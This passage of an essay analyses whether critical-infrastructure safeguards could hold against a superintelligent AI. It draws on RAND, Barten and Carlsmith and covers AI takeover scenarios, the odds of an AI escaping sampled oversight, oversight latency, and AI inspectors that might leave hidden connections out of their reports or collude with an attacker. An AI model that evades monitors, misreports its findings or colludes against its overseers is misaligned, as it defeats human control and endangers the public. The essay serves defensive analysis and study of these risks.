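Through its CI Fortify initiative, CISA asks owners to plan for weeks or months of isolation. TechInformed reports that the Australian version sets the period at three months. That is about 45 times the 48 hours in the SANS question.

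Governments also have a coordination problem. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS, points out that CISA would coordinate the national response but has no clear power to direct other agencies, and that the private companies that own most infrastructure usually don't have to cooperate. It proposes a physical operations centre, in case digital communications fail, and more joint exercises with industry. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither would supply the missing repair crews or spare parts.

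Mechanical limits are especially valuable in this kind of crisis. Staff can restart a turbine that has tripped, but a wrecked one needs parts that may take months to arrive. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace. The wait would be longer if dozens of companies needed the same parts at once.

### What mechanical limits cannot do

Most of these safety devices protect a machine by stopping it, so an attacker who only wants to stop the service can set them off. For example, an attacker could raise the pressure in a refinery until a safety device shuts it down. This does no lasting damage, but restarting the refinery can take days. Triton's makers stopped production twice, apparently by mistake.

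Other processes are too fast to run by hand. When lightning or a fallen branch causes a short circuit on a transmission line, breakers have to disconnect the line in about a tenth of a second. Freeman and colleagues note that infrastructure operators have automated many functions because people can't respond quickly enough to keep the system safe and reliable. An owner can still keep the breakers off the network, but then engineers have to visit each one to change its settings or find out why it tripped.

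Cost is also an obstacle. Steffenson argues that redesign is becoming more competitive as monitoring and incident response bills grow, but gives no figures. New plants can include mechanical limits from the start, but adding them to an old plant may mean shutting down an essential service. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, said in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) that many old systems can't easily be replaced.

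Some attacks do harm without crossing any physical limit that would trigger a safety device. Stuxnet wore centrifuges down slowly, and a thief who copies a utility's drawings doesn't raise any pressure or speed. At a water works, a small chemical tank limits a chlorine overdose, but an attacker can also turn the chlorine down while every pump and valve stays within its normal range. To catch that, someone has to test a water sample with an instrument that isn't connected to the control system.

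## Do breaches by human attackers show that the safeguards cannot hold?

Breaches by human attackers are strong evidence that owners leave ways around their safeguards, but much weaker evidence that a safeguard with no way around it would fail. Human attackers have carried malware across air gaps, signed it with stolen keys and tricked employees into sending them money, and a superintelligence could presumably do the same more easily. But most of these attackers went around the safeguard, through a contractor or a forgotten cable, and never had to overcome the physical or mathematical limit it relies on.

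Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND think engineers can build practical protection against a superintelligence, but Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory thinks the safeguards they name have already failed against human attackers.

### RAND's argument

In their own summary of their RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater make an argument with four premises:

1. Every attacker, including a superintelligence, has to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics.
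2. Engineers can build safeguards that rest on those limits.
3. Attackers will look for ways around these safeguards, especially through people, but defenders can make such attempts expensive, uncertain and easier to detect.
4. Practical security doesn't need a perfect barrier, only enough cost and delay for defenders to notice and respond.

If all four are true, practical security against a superintelligence is possible. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call this a hypothesis and want security engineers and AI researchers to test it together.

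Security engineers divide a safeguard into parts. A primitive is a building block that rests on physics or mathematics, such as the one-time pad. A protocol sets out how the primitives work together, and practices keep the protocol usable for people. A threat model states exactly what the attacker can do. In these terms, Stuxnet's makers exploited the practices at Natanz, where contractors could plug in their own laptops.

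### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In their example, an AI called AIvan wants to read a message from Alice to Bob. Each time AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add a layer of protection.

AIvan can find keys stored on a networked computer, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. AIvan now needs something or someone inside the room where the keys are kept. Alice still has to get her encrypted messages out, and a USB stick would give AIvan the route that GoldenJackal used. She could copy a very short encrypted message by hand, since a 12-byte command is only 24 characters in hexadecimal.

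The next layer is Faraday shielding, in case AIvan can pick up signals from the offline computer. Alice and Bob would also have to keep phones away, since low-frequency magnetic fields get through a cage.

They then adopt post-quantum algorithms, which protect the message if AIvan has a quantum computer. This layer differs from the others because its security depends on nobody having found a fast attack, rather than on a known law of nature. A superintelligence should excel at finding such attacks, and Mythos Preview has already weakened one candidate algorithm, HAWK.

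Finally, Alice and Bob use a one-time pad made of truly random numbers. By this stage AIvan may have discovered new physics, which wouldn't affect Shannon's proof but could undermine its assumptions. For example, AIvan might learn to predict the device that generates the numbers, or to read the pad through the wall.

The people are still a possible weakness, so RAND suggests that several of them should have to act together to use the key. Barten quotes the report's conclusion that AIvan's prospects "can be reliably made into a vanishingly small chance of success". This claim is stronger than the summary's, and it holds only if the keyholders often refuse and don't all fall for the same trick.

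Protecting Alice and Bob's secret is also easier than protecting a power grid. If AIvan cuts their link, the secret is still safe, but a grid operator who loses a link may lose control of a substation. Alice and Bob have one link to protect, while a utility may have hundreds, and the equipment at the far end has to act on each message.

### Barten's reply

Barten answered RAND in November 2025 with *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*. The argument has three premises, the last of them unstated:

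1. Human attackers have already got past the safeguards that RAND names.
2. A superintelligence could do at least as much as they did.
3. The safeguards that owners actually have will resemble the ones that failed.

So nobody should assume these safeguards will hold. The objection is to RAND's suggestion that "many existing safeguards against people accessing information might be sufficient" against an arbitrarily intelligent AI, which Barten calls clearly incorrect.

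Only one of Barten's four examples, Stuxnet, is an actual break-in. The examples for Faraday cages and cryptography are that people could be manipulated, and the example for data-flow limits is that an attacker may need very little data. Other cases support the first premise better. GoldenJackal crossed air gaps repeatedly, and the Binance thieves used the company's own signing service.

The second premise is convincing for planning, programming and persuasion, but less certain for attacks that require physical work. The gang that robbed the Northern Bank needed armed men, and Stuxnet's makers probably needed a test cascade with real uranium gas. A superintelligence without robots would have to hire or deceive people for such work, and any of them might report it.

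The third premise is a prediction about owners, who could prove it wrong by installing better safeguards. So far, many have instead left their equipment open to the internet.

Barten nevertheless supports the attempt. Protecting the target works whoever controls the AI, whether that is a hostile government, a company trying to seize power or nobody. Making an AI well-behaved doesn't have this advantage, because someone with a copy of an open model can remove its restraints. Barten also considers RAND strongest on human persuasion, and agrees that making an attacker win over more people in series would help. Barten is unsure whether this could make AIvan's chances vanishingly small, but "would be excited if this were true".

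### Which limits protect anything

RAND's first premise is hard to dispute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists many limits on a superintelligence, including the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information and the finite precision of measurements. But a limit protects a plant only if an attack would have to exceed it. Light could circle the Earth in about 0.13 seconds, so the speed of light wouldn't prevent an attack on a substation.

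Even limits on computing differ enormously in how much they protect. The paper also lists Bremermann's limit, the fastest rate at which matter can process information, which is about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. Suppose that a computer with the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, ran at this rate and could test one AES-256 key per bit. Trying every key would take

2²⁵⁶ / (1.36 × 10⁵⁰ × 6 × 10²⁴) ≈ 142 seconds.

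Bremermann's limit would therefore not save the cipher. It is the energy limit that puts the search out of reach.

Limits on what a computer can solve quickly often describe only the worst case. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through thousands of towns, yet delivery companies routinely find routes that are nearly as short. *From AGI to ASI* makes this point about approximate solutions in general. An attacker, too, needs only a plan that works, even if a better one exists. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues that computational limits are very unlikely to keep AI weak, partly because a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate gain.

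Information theory provides firmer protection. Suppose a computer picks a password of 12 random characters from the 94 on a keyboard. There are about 5 × 10²³ possibilities, and a superintelligence that had read everything the owner ever wrote would have no better chance than anyone else of guessing the password first time, because those writings contain no information about it. But it could still look for the password on the computer where the owner types it.

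### Broken principles and bypassed installations

RAND's second premise concerns principles, while Barten's examples are mostly about installations. The table separates the two.

| Safeguard | Principle | Has anyone beaten the principle? | How attackers got past it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No network signal arrives without a connection | No | People carried in USB sticks and laptops |
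| Faraday cage | Metal reflects and absorbs radio waves | No, but it never covered slow magnetic fields | Laboratory tests only |
| Data diode | Without a return path there is no return signal | No | A second, two-way cable would bypass it |
| Cap on data flow | Copying time equals size divided by rate | No, but it never covered short messages | A short command or message fits under the cap |
| One-time pad | The encrypted text fits every message of its length | No | Soviet printers duplicated pages |
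| Public-key cryptography | Nobody knows a fast method of attack | Yes, for some schemes | New mathematics, and stolen keys |

Public-key cryptography is the main exception, and a serious one because so much else depends on it. For the other safeguards, an owner's response to a breach should depend on whether the principle failed or the attacker bypassed the installation. Everyone who relies on a failed principle needs a replacement, but an owner can close the route an attacker used to bypass an installation. If FirstEnergy had removed the consultant's line at Davis-Besse, even a much more sophisticated worm could not have used it.

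But a plant's protection depends on how its safeguards are installed, and its owner can't be sure of having found every bypass. Owners usually look for bypasses by having a team attack the plant and report what it finds. Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that even a team as capable as the real attacker may miss a route that the attacker would notice. A test copy of the plant may also lack the feature that a superintelligence would exploit, since nobody knows in advance which features matter. Carlsmith suggests testing each step of a possible attack separately, so that the team can work on the real system without completing the attack. A plant could test its USB checks, network barriers and PLC passwords this way.

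### What an expensive success shows

Stuxnet crossed the air gap at Natanz, but the gap still kept out attackers who couldn't afford such an operation. How well an air gap protects a site therefore depends on who wants to get in. A barrier that costs a billion dollars to cross would protect a town's water works well, as long as the price didn't fall.

AI is making some parts of an attack cheaper. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) compares the cost of having mathematicians or AI agents look for a new way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. It estimates that half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. Each AI idea could therefore be three million times less likely to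 work and still be equally good value.

The comparison applies only to problems whose answers are easy to check. An attacker can test a factoring method on a private computer unnoticed, as often as it likes. But to test an attack on a particular plant, it needs either an accurate copy or the plant itself, where each failure may raise an alarm. Safeguards that force an attacker to experiment on the real target should therefore keep more of their value than those that rely on a hard problem. An air gap does this fairly well because the attacker can't see what is happening inside. A login that locks after a few wrong passwords does too, although an attacker could deliberately lock out the operators.

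Few successful attacks across air gaps are known, but that doesn't prove much either, because few attackers may have tried while so many plants were easier to enter.

### When detection comes too late

RAND's third and fourth premises rely heavily on detection, which Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect to give defenders "breathing room". It does so only if

time to notice + time to respond < time the attack needs.

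The Binance thieves needed only minutes. An AI can also pack its harmful actions into such a short period that reviewers identify them correctly but too late to stop them, a problem Carlsmith calls oversight latency.

Reviewers may also be unable to check everything. In an earlier essay, *Option control*, Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that needs only five harmful actions while its overseers check one action in a thousand. The chance that they check none of the five is

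0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995.

If the AI needed a thousand actions, its chance of escaping every check would fall to about 37%. Safeguards that force an attacker to take more actions therefore also improve detection. Detection is easier at many plants because they send few enough commands for a program to check them all.

Some physical processes also give defenders time that no attacker can take away. If a tank has room for another 100 cubic metres and its pipe can deliver at most 50 litres a second, it can't overflow in less than

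100 / 0.05 = 2,000 seconds,

or about 33 minutes. An operator with an independent level gauge could act in that time. A breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so for a generator like the one in the Aurora test, detection is no substitute for a protective relay that the attacker can't reach.

After the alarm, a plant can disconnect and run by hand if its staff have practised, but stopping the attacker may be much harder. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), an article in Vox, describes another RAND analysis, which considers options including a "hunter-killer" AI built to destroy an uncontrolled one. Vermeer concludes there that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. Shutting down the internet would severely disrupt society and probably still miss some copies, while a hunter-killer AI might itself get out of control.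 Defenders who can't remove the attacker have to expect it to try again, so their safeguards must hold for much longer than one attack.

### One site or a thousand

If an attacker tries 1,000 sites and has an independent 1% chance of breaching each, it will almost certainly breach at least one, and on average ten. A thief who wants an AI model or a cryptographic key needs to breach only one site that holds a copy, but an attacker who wants to black out a country needs to breach many sites at once. With these odds, the chance of breaching even 100 of the 1,000 is negligible.

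But if there is also a 1% chance that one shared flaw opens all 1,000 sites, the attacker has at least a 1% chance of taking them all. Using different equipment at different sites makes a national disaster less likely, though it doesn't make any single site safer and it gives maintenance staff more work.

An attacker that attacks the sites one after another also risks warning the rest. To avoid this, it has to prepare at every site first and then strike them all at once, as the attackers of Poland's wind and solar farms did. Defenders then have more places and more time to discover the preparations, provided they share what they find.

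Barten worries about a different kind of attack, in which an AI uses infrastructure as a weapon. It might kill 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, and frighten the rest into submission. Barten mentions poisoned food and water, nuclear power plants and hacked self-driving cars. In one RAND scenario, an AI similarly controls robots and drones as well as water and power supplies.

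Mechanical limits can reduce the harm that some of this equipment can do to people. But an attacker that only wants to kill can choose the least protected means, and a well-defended water works would not stop it from making a new disease. This is a good objection to expecting infrastructure safeguards to prevent an AI takeover. It is a weaker objection to RAND's stated aim, which Barten quotes as protecting "U.S. critical and digital infrastructure".

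### The time it takes

A sound safeguard is useless if it arrives too late. RAND says that defenders must evaluate their security repeatedly, and Barten replies that this could take years. That is too long if AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within months.

Military planners already have this problem. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory write that defence planning depends on both the pace of building defences and the pace of scientific progress, and they expect AI to put the two out of step. Even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade, and industrial equipment lasts about as long. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the length would double about 7.7 times (36 / 4.7) during a three-year upgrade, an increase of about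 200-fold.

The delay has more to do with existing software than with a lack of ideas. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that researchers have known most of the techniques for building secure computers since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and devices it has been given permission to use. An attacker who hijacked a program for displaying water levels could not use it to start a pump. But the world has built trillions of dollars' worth of software on weaker foundations, and few owners will rebuild it from scratch.

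Peterson and colleagues don't expect a disaster to change this. They think frightened organisations would spend even more on familiar methods that can't work, because unfamiliar ones would look too risky in an emergency. They propose letting secure systems grow alongside the old ones until they can take over, much as building codes require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. They consider software for the electric grid by far the most urgent case. Gradual replacement is realistic but slow, as Barten complains.

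The delay varies between safeguards. A technician can unplug a modem in minutes, whereas replacing the cryptography in thousands of PLCs takes years. Some safeguards also need re-evaluating less often than others. Shannon's proof has not needed revision since 1949, and a diode with no return fibre will work the same way whatever AI models can do next year. Owners would still have to check that nobody has reused a pad or added a second cable, but these checks don't become harder as AI improves unless the AI can deceive the people doing the checking.

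### Unknown physics

Barten also doubts that cryptography would help against an AI that developed new science, as people once developed the atomic bomb, or that pushed a large object from space towards Earth. A superintelligence might make two kinds of discoveries, which threaten the safeguards in different ways.

An AI might find that a limit we rely on is wrong. This seems unlikely for limits that scientists have tested heavily. Relativity and quantum mechanics replaced Newton's physics, but the old equations remained accurate for large, slow objects such as bridges. A new theory would similarly have to agree with all existing measurements of radio waves and copper.

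An AI attacker is more likely to find an effect that nobody has guarded against than to discover new physics. Researchers have repeatedly found such effects within known physics. Computer screens gave off readable radio waves for years before van Eck's demonstration, and ordinary phones contained compasses before anyone used one to receive data from an isolated computer. Engineers can't design a defence specifically for a channel they don't know about, but more distance, fewer devices in the room and less equipment overall would weaken or remove many undiscovered channels.

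### Whether only a superintelligence can stop one

Carlsmith examines a more general reason for pessimism, which is that a superintelligence might use strategies that humans could not have thought of and blocked in advance, or could not recognise until it was too late to stop them. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of a confined superintelligence that "sooner or later, it will out".

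On this view, only another superintelligence could stop a superintelligent attacker, so the defenders would need superintelligent helpers, which might join forces with the attacker. An AI that inspects a plant for hidden connections could leave one out of its report, and no human would know. Carlsmith suggests planting known faults to see whether the inspector reports them, and restricting communication between the AIs. But a superintelligence might recognise the planted faults, and Carlsmith calls relying on helpers that nobody can trust "an extremely dicey game".

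Even so, Carlsmith finds the view "worryingly plausible" but not certain. *Option control* lists ways it could be false. Defenders might get superhuman help from AI systems that have no goals of their own, use ordinary tools that people can check, or find areas where defence is much easier than attack.

RAND's best examples are of this last kind. People can see that a diode has only one fibre, or follow the proof of the one-time pad, without a superintelligent helper, and a superintelligent attacker can't refute either. But this exception is narrow, because people can check one link this way but not a national grid with millions of devices, suppliers and employees. For a system of that size, Carlsmith seems right that blocking every route looks extremely challenging without trustworthy help from better-than-human AI.

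Blocking some of the routes can still help. An AI whose only path to power is risky has more reason to cooperate than one with many easy paths, because it could try, fail and lose what it already has. Carlsmith is also more hopeful about AIs roughly as capable as people, since humans have a better chance of recognising their strategies. Defenders could use such AIs to strengthen their systems before more powerful ones exist, so a safeguard that would eventually fail against a superintelligence may still be worth having for the years it gains.

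### Whether AI helps defenders more

If defenders can get AI they trust, it might help them more than it helps attackers. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a 2025 post from Barten's organisation, considers whether friendly AI could give defenders the advantage and so reduce the need for a worldwide pause in AI development, which would be hard to agree on.

Defenders have some advantages. They own the drawings, code and equipment, so they can test openly and as often as they like. When a vendor fixes a flaw, every customer can benefit. Carlsmith adds that recognising an attack in progress should be easier than predicting every possible attack. AI is also helping defenders remove whole classes of error by writing the proofs that formally verified code requires.

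The difficulty for infrastructure is the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. Suppose that AI finds 12 serious flaws a year in a product, and that attackers learn of each one at the same time as the owner. If the owner installs every fix within a week, the average number of open flaws is

12 × 7/365 ≈ 0.23.

If 12 flaws are found a year and a plant has to wait six months for each fix, it has an average of 12 × 0.5 = 6 open flaws, so there is nearly always a way in. If AI finds flaws ten times faster for both sides, the plant has 60 open flaws on average, while an owner who fixes them quickly has about two. Better AI therefore favours owners who can update quickly, and most plants can't. Those plants gain more from using AI to find connections they can remove, because a flaw in a PLC is of little use to an attacker who can't reach it.
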